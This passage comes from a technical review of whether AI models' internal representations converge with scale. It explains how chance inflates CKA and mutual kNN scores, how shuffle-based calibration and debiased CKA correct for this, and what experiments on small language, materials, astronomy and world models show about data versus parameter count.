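Chance affects mutual kNN differently, because the score expected by chance does not depend on model width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one model has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1), or 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098 in the setting of Huh and colleagues. Their top score of 0.16 is about 16 times the chance score. In the six-word example, the chance score is 2/5 = 0.4, so the 0.67 is only about 1.7 times chance.

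The table above overstates chance CKA for real models, because the entries in their vectors are strongly correlated. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling, √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1). P_A and P_B are the *participation ratios* of the two layers, which measure how many dimensions the variation in each layer's vectors effectively fills. Two layers with 5,120 entries each that effectively vary in only 50 dimensions have a chance CKA of 50/1,023 ≈ 0.05, not 0.83. Effective dimension therefore biases a comparison between small and large models only to the extent that it grows with model size.

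Murphy and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains as they looked at the same pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures, CKA fell only slightly for one type of brain scan and did not fall at all for the other. Without the shuffled comparison, the effect would have made the scores for both types of scan look like evidence that the networks resemble the brain.

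A simple remedy is to use more inputs. By the same approximation, 100,000 inputs would reduce the chance score for uncorrelated layers of width 5,120 to 0.05. When models of different sizes are compared on only about a thousand inputs, a rise in uncorrected CKA is weak evidence of convergence.

### Deeper models offer more pairs to choose from

Nobody knows in advance which layer of a vision model should match which layer of a language model, so Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Others have done the same. The highest of many scores tends to be high even if all of them are noise, and deeper models have more pairs to score, so this method tends to inflate their scores more.

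Suppose that chance scores have mean μ and that their fluctuations have a typical size of σ. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most

μ + C σ √(log M),

where C is a constant that can be set to 3. The bound holds even if the scores of different pairs are correlated.

A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32, a typical depth at around 8 billion parameters, have 24 × 32 = 768 layer pairs. With an 80-layer language model, typical at 70 billion parameters, the number of pairs rises to 24 × 80 = 1,920. This is 2.5 times as many, but the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs rises by only 7%, from 2.58 to 2.75.

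Depth barely raises the maximum mutual kNN score expected by chance. If the overlaps for the 1,024 inputs varied independently, chance scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.001. If the scores were also independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum would be 0.0127 for the 32-layer model and 0.0130 for the 80-layer model. The difference shrinks further because adjacent layers have similar representations, which means the 80-layer model's 1,920 layer pairs provide far fewer than 1,920 independent chances of a high score. Depth therefore cannot explain mutual kNN scores of 0.1 or more.

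Depth matters more for CKA because each layer has its own effective dimension and therefore its own chance level. A search over all pairs of layers can pick out layers whose chance level is high, and a deeper model has more layers where this could happen.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both distortions by measuring what chance would produce in exactly the same analysis. The procedure works with any similarity score:

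1. Compute the score for the real pairing of inputs. If the study reports the best layer pair, compute all the pairs and take the maximum.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture now has a random caption, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair. Every layer of the model gets the same shuffle, which preserves the correlations between layers.
3. Do this K times, pool the K shuffled scores with the real one, and sort them. With K = 200 and a significance level of 5%, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
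4. Replace the real score s by (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible value, usually 1. If the result is negative, report zero.

Calibration reduces a CKA of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 to 0.25. It barely changes a mutual kNN score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013, which becomes 0.15. Shuffling takes little compute because the models do not have to run again. On a consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for linear CKA and 52 for mutual kNN.

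If two models are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be interchangeable. If some inputs belong together, such as several captions of one photograph, the shuffle has to keep those groups intact.

#### Tests on artificial data

Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial pairs of unrelated representations, for which the correct score is zero. The representations had widths from 128 to 2,048 and between 128 and 4,096 inputs, with either bell-shaped or heavier-tailed noise. Raw CKA rose as width grew relative to the number of inputs. Uncorrected RSA stayed close to zero, unlike uncorrected CKA and Procrustes. The calibrated scores stayed at zero in every setting, and the false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%.

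In the next test, the two representations shared a signal. Detection rates rose quickly as the signal got stronger, so the correction didn't remove all evidence of similarity. When noise overwhelmed the signal, raw scores were still about 0.4 to 0.6, while the calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

One test of depth used unrelated pairs of artificial models with between 2 and 128 layers. The highest raw CKA across layer pairs rose with the number of layers. It also rose when each layer pair was calibrated separately before taking the maximum. Calibrating the maximum itself removed the increase.

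As the theory predicts, the threshold rose with the combined width of the two layers within two families of real vision models whose members differ mainly in width. The correlation was 0.88, with the number of inputs held fixed.

#### When the correction distorts the trend

Calibrating a maximum can itself distort the score, a problem Shi and colleagues traced to the threshold. The layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold, and it need not be the pair with the best real match. Suppose a small model's best pair scores 0.50, a large model's best pair scores 0.60, and the chance level is 0.10 for both. Suppose also that another pair has a chance level of 0.20 in the small model, and another has one of 0.40 in the large model. Calibrating the maximum gives about (0.50 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.38 for the small model and (0.60 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.33 for the large one. Alignment appears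 to fall with size, although the best-matching layers agree more.

Mutual kNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. With CKA, researchers can avoid it by choosing the layers in advance, for example those halfway through each model. The disagreement over whether calibrated CKA still rises with size depends largely on how the layers are chosen.

### Debiased CKA

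There is also a correction made specifically for CKA. Since the inflation comes from the diagonal of the similarity tables, where each input meets itself, *debiased* CKA leaves the diagonal out. Let K and L be the two tables with zeros on the diagonal, kᵢ and lᵢ the sums of their rows, and k and l the sums of all their entries. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) H(L, L)), where

H(K, L) = [Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + k l / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

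The second and third terms subtract the averages. After shuffling, the expected score is exactly zero, and real scores can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed at zero. In the brain recordings, the debiased version was zero for shuffled data, but for correctly matched data it showed a small positive alignment for one type of scan and none for the other.

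Murphy and Brostow used debiased CKA, which Gröger and colleagues found closely matches their own calibrated CKA when comparing single layers. Debiasing doesn't correct for the search over layer pairs, but the search can inflate the score only slightly here. By a formula from Shi and colleagues, chance scores for 1,024 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the best of 1,920 independent pairs would reach only about 0.005 by chance. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words, their late-layer score fell from 0.78 to 0.002. Width is therefore very unlikely to explain the high alignment they report.

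Debiased CKA can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that it can come arbitrarily close to zero for perfectly aligned representations if researchers record only a small sample of the neurons. This matters for brain recordings, but in AI models researchers can usually read every entry of a layer.

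### Agreement that shuffling leaves in place

A calibrated score above zero means that two models agree more on correctly paired inputs than on shuffled ones, but it doesn't show why. The models may have both learned about the world or trained on the same web pages, or their similar designs may process any text in similar ways. Shuffling destroys all of these kinds of agreement, so they are missing from the shuffled score, and subtracting it leaves them in the calibrated score.

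Untrained networks have learned nothing, so comparing them shows how much of the agreement comes from design. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that in middle layers, untrained language models appeared more aligned than trained ones on both CKA and Procrustes. Presumably even a network with random parameters preserves some properties of a sentence, such as its length and which words it repeats, and two such networks of similar design preserve much the same ones.

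The same study compared trained models of different designs. Three models that read text from left to right had CKA scores of 0.16 to 0.42 with one another in middle layers, but none scored above 0.11 with a fourth model, which reads in both directions. Most large language models today read from left to right, so some of the similarity between them may reflect their shared design. Four models are too few to settle the matter, and results from a rank-based score were inconclusive.

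*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of separately trained vision and language models with those of other kinds of pairs, which helps to judge how large a score is. With good captions, mutual kNN between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, more than between the image and text halves of CLIP, which is explicitly trained to match pictures to captions. A score of 0.3 is thus high for models that have never seen each other's kind of data, though two models of the same modality reached about 0.5.

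### Other choices that move the score

#### Tokens and layers

A language model produces a vector for every token of a caption, so a study has to reduce them to one. Huh and colleagues averaged them because the last token alone showed no strong alignment with vision models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports a similar result for text that a model writes itself. The average over the generated tokens aligned better with vision models than any single token did, and adding more tokens improved the alignment.

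Herbst and colleagues mapped the alignment scores for every pair of layers. Between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, mutual kNN peaked at 0.143, for layers 21 and 30. The final layer was never the best match in the comparisons they mapped, and was sometimes far from it. Comparing only final layers avoids the search over pairs but may understate alignment.

#### The inputs

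Two models can agree well on one set of inputs and poorly on another. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits* measured an average RSA of 0.48 between language models on varied sentences, but only 0.33 on sentences that all had the same grammatical form. Varied sentences differ in topic, which makes agreement easier. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA among 23 language models on four collections of text. The similarities between models on encyclopedia articles matched those on school mathematics problems relatively poorly.

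Captions add noise, because each one mentions some things in a picture and leaves out others. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) uses several captions per scene to separate this noise from real disagreement. Under the paper's assumptions, the measured CKA equals the true alignment, which is the alignment between the two models' average representations of each scene, multiplied by a reliability factor between 0 and 1 for each modality. If the true alignment is 0.4, the captions' reliability is 0.5 and the pictures' reliability is 1, the measured score is 0.2. Kutlu tested the method on 5,000 video clips. Using two captions per clip, it predicted the alignment measured with averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions, with a mean error of at most 0.004.

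Reliability varies with model size, which can make larger models look less aligned than they are. In the Pythia family, raw alignment with a vision model fell as the language models grew. Kutlu attributes much of that fall to the larger models' vectors varying more between captions of the same scene. A sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had higher raw scores than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study, but after correction for reliability it fell behind the Pythia models on the video clips.

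#### The number of neighbours

Mutual kNN rises with k for any pair of models. Koepke and colleagues point out that it reaches 1 when k covers all the other inputs, since both neighbour sets are then identical. With 1,024 inputs, raising k from 10 to 100 raises the chance level from about 0.01 to 0.1. Scores are therefore comparable only when k and gallery size are the same. Near-duplicate inputs can also inflate the score, because almost any model will place them side by side, so Koepke and colleagues removed them from their larger galleries.

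#### Extreme values

Representations in language models tend to have a few enormous values, which can dominate every distance. Huh and colleagues cut off values above the 95th percentile before comparing models. This step alone raised the average CKA between ordinary late-layer representations from 0.76 to 0.88 for the language models that Murphy and Brostow compared.

The cut-off for extreme values can even reverse a trend with model size. Shi and colleagues measured alignment at middle layers between a set of vision models and BLOOMZ language models with 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters. With the cut-off, the rank correlation between model size and alignment was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual kNN. Without it, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92, although the models, inputs and layers were the same. Shi and colleagues had already subtracted the chance level in both cases, so that correction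 does not prevent the reversal. Until someone explains why a few extreme values matter so much, neither trend is reliable evidence of how alignment changes as BLOOMZ models grow.

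## Evidence from models below 3 billion parameters

A language model with 100 million parameters takes so little compute to train that researchers can train dozens of copies and change one factor at a time, such as the random seed, the width or the amount of text. Comparisons of released models rarely isolate one factor, because a developer's larger models tend to differ from its smaller ones in several ways. Small models therefore offer the cleanest tests of what makes representations alike. However, few of these tests vary only the parameter count.

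### Width and seed in early networks

Early experiments used image classifiers. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA, a score for comparing networks, and confirmed a 2018 finding that networks trained from different random starting values are more alike when they are wider. They also found that similarity stops rising with width sooner in early layers than in later ones. They did not correct for chance similarity, which raises CKA in wide layers, so part of the increase with width may come from the score itself.

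*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) summarises a 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that both width and depth affect how similar hidden representations are. In networks that were large for their amount of training data, they found long runs of neighbouring layers with nearly identical representations. These runs differed from one trained network to the next, while the layers outside them were often similar. Adding parameters without adding data can therefore make some layers less alike across networks.

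For text, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two copies of BERT base (about 110 million parameters) that started from different random seeds. Measured by CKA, layer 7 of one copy was more similar to layer 7 of the other than to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same copy, so changing the layer affected similarity more than changing the seed.

The same experiments also showed that a small part of a representation largely determines its CKA score. A layer's vectors vary much more along some directions, called principal components, than along others. The researchers deleted these components one by one, starting with those along which the vectors varied least. They had to delete almost all of them before CKA changed as much as it does between networks trained from different seeds. Two networks can therefore score highly on CKA because they share a few dominant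 directions, even if they differ in most of the others.

### Language models that differ only in their seed

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia family of language models, bringing the total to ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs use the same collection of text and the same number of training steps. Each run's seed determines its starting parameters and how documents are mixed into batches.

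Runs of the same size usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 from step 10,000 until training ended at step 143,000. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

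Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech or sentiment from a model's representations. Probes worked about equally well across seeds and better on larger models. This shows that models trained with different seeds encode similar information, but not that they arrange it similarly, since two models can both separate nouns from verbs but place different nouns near each other.

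Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss. Such outliers are a problem for studies with only one run per size. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used CKA to compare Pythia models with 1, 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The middle layers of the 1-billion and 1.4-billion models resembled those of the largest model, but the 2.8-billion model differed from all the others in its middle layers. Near the input, it had a block of only two similar layers, while the other three models had a block of three. With one run per size, we can't tell whether these differences come from the model's design or from an unlucky training run.

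#### Outputs become more alike in larger models

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025), the comparison covers five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. It concerns the models' predictions, not their hidden layers. If two runs assign probabilities p(s) and q(s) to each possible next token s, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

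KL(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)].

The divergence is zero when two runs make identical predictions. If only two tokens are possible, and one run gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.37. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

The similarity between runs went through four phases:

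1. Until about step 16, every run gave nearly equal probability to all tokens, so the runs hardly differed.
2. Up to about step 256, they became much more alike as they all learned how common each token is.
3. Up to about step 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use context.
4. After that, they slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster.

The smallest models barely recovered from the third phase and ended training about as different from one another as they began.

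This result shows how the similarity of models' outputs changes with parameter count when the training text is held fixed, a comparison that is rare in this literature. But similar outputs do not guarantee similar representations, as the identifiability results above showed. The third phase also does not fit well with the idea that better models are more alike, because the runs became less alike while every one of them was improving at prediction.

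The gains were also uneven. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended up further apart than before training. An average over ordinary text is weighted towards common words, so it can hide disagreement about the words that carry most of the content.

#### Representations match after a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared the internal representations of nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70M. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. A dictionary learned from one copy reconstructed the other copies' representations less accurately than the average vector did. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of data, the same dictionary explained 85% to 99% of the variance in another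 copy's representations. It explained the most in the middle of the network and the least before the first block of layers.

At 70 million parameters, different seeds already lead to representations that are nearly the same up to a rotation. This is consistent with the finding that small models' outputs remain different, because explained variance, like CKA, depends mostly on the directions in which vectors vary most. Differences in the remaining directions can still affect predictions.

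Statistical tests could not distinguish the rotations between copies from random rotations, and the rotations were not close to a simple renumbering of units. This suggests that a unit in one copy usually has no exact counterpart in another.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, found that individual units match across models, but only slightly better than arbitrary directions do. They gave 627 sentences to 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, plus a version of Pythia-160M trained from a second random seed. They paired each unit in one model with the unit in another whose activity was most strongly correlated with it, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences.

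The average correlation between two runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds was 0.30. Across all 12 comparisons with Pythia-160M, the average was 0.27. A random rotation lowered the correlation slightly in every comparison, bringing the average to 0.25. By this measure, a second run of the same model is only a little more similar than a model from another family. That is evidence that the common structure does not depend on a shared training recipe, but it does not show whether similarity increases with model size.

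### More text, more alignment

The clearest experiment on training data uses Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) gave the same sentences, in translation, to models for nine languages, trained on 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 megabytes of text. They then used CKA to compare the models' last layers for all 36 pairs of languages. As a control, they shuffled the sentences of one language to pair each with the wrong translation.

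With 1,000 megabytes of text, CKA averaged 0.78 on one standard set of translations, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. This score gives later tokens more weight when combining a sentence's tokens into one vector. A plain average of the tokens gave 0.72, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Comparing individual words with their translations gave a much lower 0.38, but the shuffled score also fell, to 0.03.

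Alignment rose with each increase in training text from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, whichever way the researchers combined the tokens. The models trained on 5 and 10 megabytes have 39 million parameters, and those trained on 100 and 1,000 megabytes have 125 million, so the steps from 5 to 10 and from 100 to 1,000 megabytes change only the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues also list model scale among the factors that strengthen alignment, but its effect cannot be separated from that of data in Goldfish, because model size changes only between 10 and 100 megabytes, when the text also increases tenfold.

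Leakage of English into the other training texts is unlikely to explain the result. In a check of 5,000 lines per language, at most 0.1% of the lines in the other eight languages were confidently identified as English. Models trained on more similar languages were more alike. The English and German models scored 0.82, while the Chinese and Arabic models scored 0.64. Across the 36 pairs, the rank correlation between alignment and grammatical distance was −0.64. The correlation with the models' average prediction error was −0.43, so better models were also more alike, but grammatical distance was the stronger predictor.

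#### Five independent models

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from different developers, trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average last-layer CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. Scores for individual pairs ranged from 0.61 for Chinese and Polish to 0.84 for English and Portuguese. Rescaling the averages so that the shuffled score becomes zero gives about 0.65 for these models and 0.73 for the Goldfish models trained on 1,000 megabytes of text.

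The five larger models did not score higher, despite having roughly ten times as many parameters. This isn't evidence that alignment falls with size, because the two groups cover different languages, and the larger models also differ in design, vocabulary and training data. The result does show that the alignment between Goldfish models isn't just a product of their common design.

#### Moving facts from one model to another

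When sentence vectors from two Goldfish models were compared directly, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other model was its translation in only 0.2% of cases. Rotating one model's vectors to best fit the other's raised this to 88.7%. A general linear map, which can also stretch the axes, reproduced the vectors more accurately but matched only 81.4% of sentences to their translations.

The researchers then used these rotations to transfer facts. They took the English model's representation of one country, rotated it, and inserted it into the German model while that model was processing a sentence about the capital of another country. This raised the probability of the inserted country's capital in 85% of tests, compared with 98% when they used the German model's own representation of the country and about 50% when they used random vectors. Across five target languages, the success rate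 for rotated English representations ranged from 66% to 85%. Even models with 125 million parameters therefore share structure that affects their behavior as well as their CKA scores.

#### Why more data might help

In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain such results with artificial languages. Each sentence starts as one symbol at the top of a tree. Rules replace each symbol with two others, producing 16 tokens after four rounds. Two languages can share the upper rules but differ in the lower ones, much as a sentence and its translation share a meaning but not words.

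The best way to predict the next token is to work up the tree from the tokens seen so far, inferring the hidden symbols at each level, and then work back down to the next token. If successive layers carry out these steps, the layers near the input and output mostly handle rules specific to one language, and only the middle layers hold the symbols the languages share.

Doshi and colleagues trained small networks with eight layers and a width of 512, or roughly 25 million parameters. When two of these networks learned different languages, their representations of translated sentences were dissimilar near the input, most similar in the middle, and less similar near the output. The similarity was stronger when the languages shared more upper rules.

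Networks learn such grammars from the bottom up, and each further level takes more training sentences. A network trained on little data learns only the lower rules, which are the ones that differ between languages. With more data, it also learns the upper rules, which the languages share, and so becomes more like its counterpart. Extra depth does not have the same effect. The calculation takes seven steps, and once a network had a layer for each, further layers only spread the same pattern over more layers.

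Real models only partly fit this account. CKA between Goldfish models was roughly constant across layers, and CKA between an English Goldfish model and Pythia-160M was lowest in the middle layers. The artificial-language experiments compared neighbourhoods instead of using CKA, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the theory offers a reason why similarity could grow with data and stop growing with model size.

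### Separating the factors in existing models

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared 24 released models with up to 4 billion parameters to estimate which model properties go with high alignment. Six were language models, six produced vectors for texts, six produced them for images, and six handled both texts and images. Each model in the last group supplied two representations, which made 30 representations and 435 pairs.

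They measured mutual kNN with k = 10 on samples of 1,000 captioned pictures. They always used the language models' middle layer, which avoids searching over layers. They did not calibrate these scores, but the chance level is the same for every pair.

Bangachev and colleagues then used a regression to predict each pair's alignment from parameter count, depth, width, training data, release year, modality and training objective. For each numerical property, they included both the smaller and the larger value in the pair. Alignment was higher when the less-trained model in a pair had been trained on more text or images, and when the older model had been released more recently. Pairs of models trained only on text were also more aligned. They do not single out parameter count, depth or width as important.

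This is weak evidence that size has no effect, because model size, the amount of training data and release year rise together. The regression also penalises large coefficients, which tends to spread the estimated effect across correlated properties. Release year may also reflect improvements in data quality or training methods.

#### Common words are more alike

Another experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem by comparing different words within the same pair of models. They sorted common English words by frequency and measured the alignment between language models and text-embedding models on 500 words at a time. Alignment was higher for more frequent words and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency.

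This is how random error usually behaves. Averaging four times as many observations halves the error, so a word that appears four times as often should have a representation with half as much noise. The trend remained when the comparison included only words that every model treats as a single token, or only nouns, verbs or adjectives. Each pair of models stays the same throughout, so neither parameter count nor design can explain the trend. It also fits the earlier result that different seeds of Pythia agree best on frequent tokens.

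#### A model of signal, interference and noise

Bangachev and colleagues put these findings into a simple statistical model. Each input has a few attributes, and each attribute has its own direction in a model's representation. The vector for "dog", for example, might be the sum of directions for "animal", "pet" and "four-legged", plus noise. The inner product of two inputs' vectors then has three parts:

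⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ = shared attributes + interference + noise.

The first part comes from the attributes the two inputs share. Interference arises when the directions for different attributes are not quite at right angles, so that, for example, "pet" contributes a little to "furniture". Noise comes from limited training data. Two models agree more when interference and noise are small, because the first part depends on the inputs and not on the model.

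More data reduces noise, and greater width should reduce interference, since a space with more dimensions has room for more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. When the researchers extracted 16,384 attribute directions from each of the 30 representations, the directions overlapped less in wider representations. Width could therefore produce a real rise in alignment, in addition to the spurious rise in uncorrected CKA. The model doesn't specify how large that effect would be, but it must shrink as interference approaches zero.

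#### Translation without paired texts

All the scores so far need paired inputs, such as the same sentence in two languages. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues learned to translate vectors from one text-embedding model to another without such pairs. These models turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. Training pushes the translated vectors to resemble the target model's own vectors, and requires a vector translated into the other model's space and back to return to where it started.

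The method worked between models with different architectures, training data and sizes. It can work only if the overall shapes of two sets of vectors are similar enough to reveal which regions correspond without any matched texts. This is stronger evidence of a common structure than a high CKA score, but it shows only that existing models are highly aligned. To be evidence that alignment increases with size, translation would have to get easier between larger models.

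### Models of molecules, galaxies and simulated worlds

#### Molecules and materials

Scientific models allow a test of convergence outside language, and they often have far fewer parameters than language models. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including a few general language models. Some read chemical formulas written as text, while others take the 3D positions of atoms. The main similarity score was a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours. The researchers did not rescale it for chance, but chance should have little effect with up to 50,000 structures per dataset.

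Many of the materials models predict a structure's energy, so their error on this task is a common measure of performance. These models range from about 1 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and those with lower error were more similar to the best one, UMA Medium. The pattern also held within model families. For example, EquiformerV2 has versions with 31, 87 and 154 million parameters trained on the same dataset, and the larger, more accurate versions were more similar to UMA Medium.

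This trend with model size appears with data held fixed, although there is only one run per size. The reference model, UMA Medium, is both the largest and the best of the energy models, so a larger model might resemble it for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A test on small molecules helps separate the effects of size and accuracy. The most accurate model in that test had only 26 million parameters, yet other models became more similar to it as their errors fell. MACE-OFF was an exception, with low error but little similarity to the other strong models.

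Training data had a large influence here too. On materials like those in the training sets, models trained on the same data were consistently more alike than models with the same architecture but different data. On unfamiliar large molecules, models grouped by architecture instead, and nearly all of them were inaccurate but highly similar on measures of overall structure. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that these models had all lost the same important information. High alignment can therefore be a sign of shared failure, so a forecaster who sees it should also check how well the models perform.

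#### Galaxies

In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested 11 model families on images and spectra of the same galaxies from different telescopes. The models ranged from 15 million to 28 billion parameters. Most had fewer than 3 billion, and nearly all were trained on ordinary pictures. The researchers calibrated both mutual kNN and CKA by shuffling.

The study tested for a size trend in two ways. It checked whether neighbouring sizes within a model family become more alike as the models get larger, for instance whether the third and fourth sizes are more similar to each other than the second and third are. It also checked whether larger models give more similar representations of the same galaxy observed with two instruments. Similarity measured by mutual kNN rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons, while 48 would be expected by chance. Similarity measured by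 CKA showed no significant trend.

The evidence for a rise is weaker than the reported significance level of 0.02 suggests. That calculation assumes the 96 comparisons are independent, but the same models appear in many of them. The gaps between neighbouring sizes also vary, and two models may be more alike simply because they are closer in size. The comparisons between instruments usually involve only one model, so they mostly test how consistently a model represents a galaxy, not whether two models agree.

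Two model families are exceptions. In DINOv3, alignment rose in only 9 of 27 comparisons, against 51 of 69 for all the other models. The smaller DINOv3 models learned by imitating the largest one, and the larger of them were more like that teacher but less like models from other families. PaliGemma combines an image network with a language model. Its larger versions have a bigger language model but the same image network, and they did not recover more information about galaxies. Where a developer adds parameters and what the model learns to imitate can matter more than the number of parameters.

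Performance tracked mutual kNN between instruments more closely. The researchers tested how well a linear predictor could estimate a galaxy's distance, mass and star formation rate from each model's representation. Models that did better had higher mutual kNN, even after adjusting for parameter count and model family.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers found no size trend. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, examined every layer of 36 models and corrected for the search over layers. All 139 comparisons between instruments showed more neighbourhood agreement than chance. But after adjusting for width, family and telescope survey, larger models were no more aligned than smaller ones, and in the final layer they were, if anything, less aligned. This is a strict test, because if size works mainly by making layers wider, adjusting for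 width removes part of its effect.

The same study also shows that neighbourhood agreement on its own has limited practical value. A linear predictor of redshift, a measure of distance, explained half of the variance on average when trained and tested on the same survey, but always did worse than guessing the average when applied to the same galaxies in another survey. The researchers deliberately did not adjust the two sets of representations to fit each other, whereas the transfers between language models worked only after a rotation.

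#### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, such as a robot pushing a block. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built several world models, each combining a fixed, pretrained image network with a newly trained six-layer predictor. The predictors all had the same design, but the image networks differed in training method and architecture. The researchers used the predictor built on the smallest version of the vision model DINOv2 as a reference and measured the other predictors' mutual kNN with it in five simulated environments.

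Over ten rounds of training, predictors built on two other kinds of image transformer, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference in most environments. The similarity of a predictor built on ResNet, an older kind of image network, stayed low. In most cases, the predictors' similarity fell below that of their image networks early in training, then rose again as they learned, so it did not simply come from the image networks. Training for up to 50 rounds kept the ranking broadly the same but did not steadily increase similarity further.

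This slope is measured over training time, not model size. Predictors built on larger versions of DINOv2 were the closest to the reference, but they were close from the start, probably because their image networks belong to the same family as the reference's. Li and colleagues also note that similarity was partly independent of how well the models planned actions.

### Level or slope?

The studies differ too much in design for their scores to be compared, but we can compare what each one varied and whether it found a trend.

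| Study | Parameters | What varied | Score and treatment of chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehlauer and colleagues | 14–410 million | Seed and size | Divergence of outputs; no correction needed | Slope with size, for outputs only |
| *Polymorphism Is Rotation* | 70 million | Seed | Variance explained after rotation; unrotated comparison | High level |
| de Varda and colleagues | 124 million–3 billion | Seed and family | Correlation of single units; random rotations as control | Modest level |
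| Zhou and colleagues | 39–125 million; five models of 1–1.5 billion | Text and language | CKA; shuffled scores shown separately | Slope with data; high level |
| Doshi and colleagues | Roughly 25 million | Grammar and data | Neighbourhood scores; known chance level | Slope with data |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Up to 4 billion | Many properties at once | Mutual kNN; same chance level for all pairs | Slope with data and release year |
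| Edamadaka and colleagues | About 1 million–1.4 billion for energy models | Data, design and size | Neighbour-based CKA; not calibrated | Slope with performance |
| Borrell and colleagues | 15 million–28 billion | Size within families | Mutual kNN and CKA; calibrated | Weak slope for mutual kNN, none for CKA |
| Duraphe and colleagues | 36 models of various sizes | Size, adjusted for width | Mutual kNN; calibrated | Above chance, no slope with size |
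| Li and colleagues | Predictor of fixed size | Image network and training time | Mutual kNN; not calibrated | Slope over training for some models |

The evidence that models become more alike is stronger for more training data than for more parameters. The evidence for data comes from a direct experiment on language models, a theory that predicts the effect, and a comparison of common and rare words within the same models. For parameter count with data held fixed, the best evidence covers the outputs of models with up to 410 million parameters and a single family of materials models, while the astronomy results conflict. Even if parameter count has its own effect, it may fade early. Murphy and Brostow saw agreement between language-model families level off near 1 billion parameters, a size that small-model experiments can reach.

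## Vision and language models: does alignment keep rising?

The experiments on small models mostly compared networks that take the same kind of input. The best-known evidence for the Platonic hypothesis comes instead from comparing vision models with language models, some of which have 65 or 70 billion parameters. Since 2024, other researchers have repeated the comparison with newer models, many more pictures and better captions, and they disagree about whether alignment is still rising.

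### The original experiments

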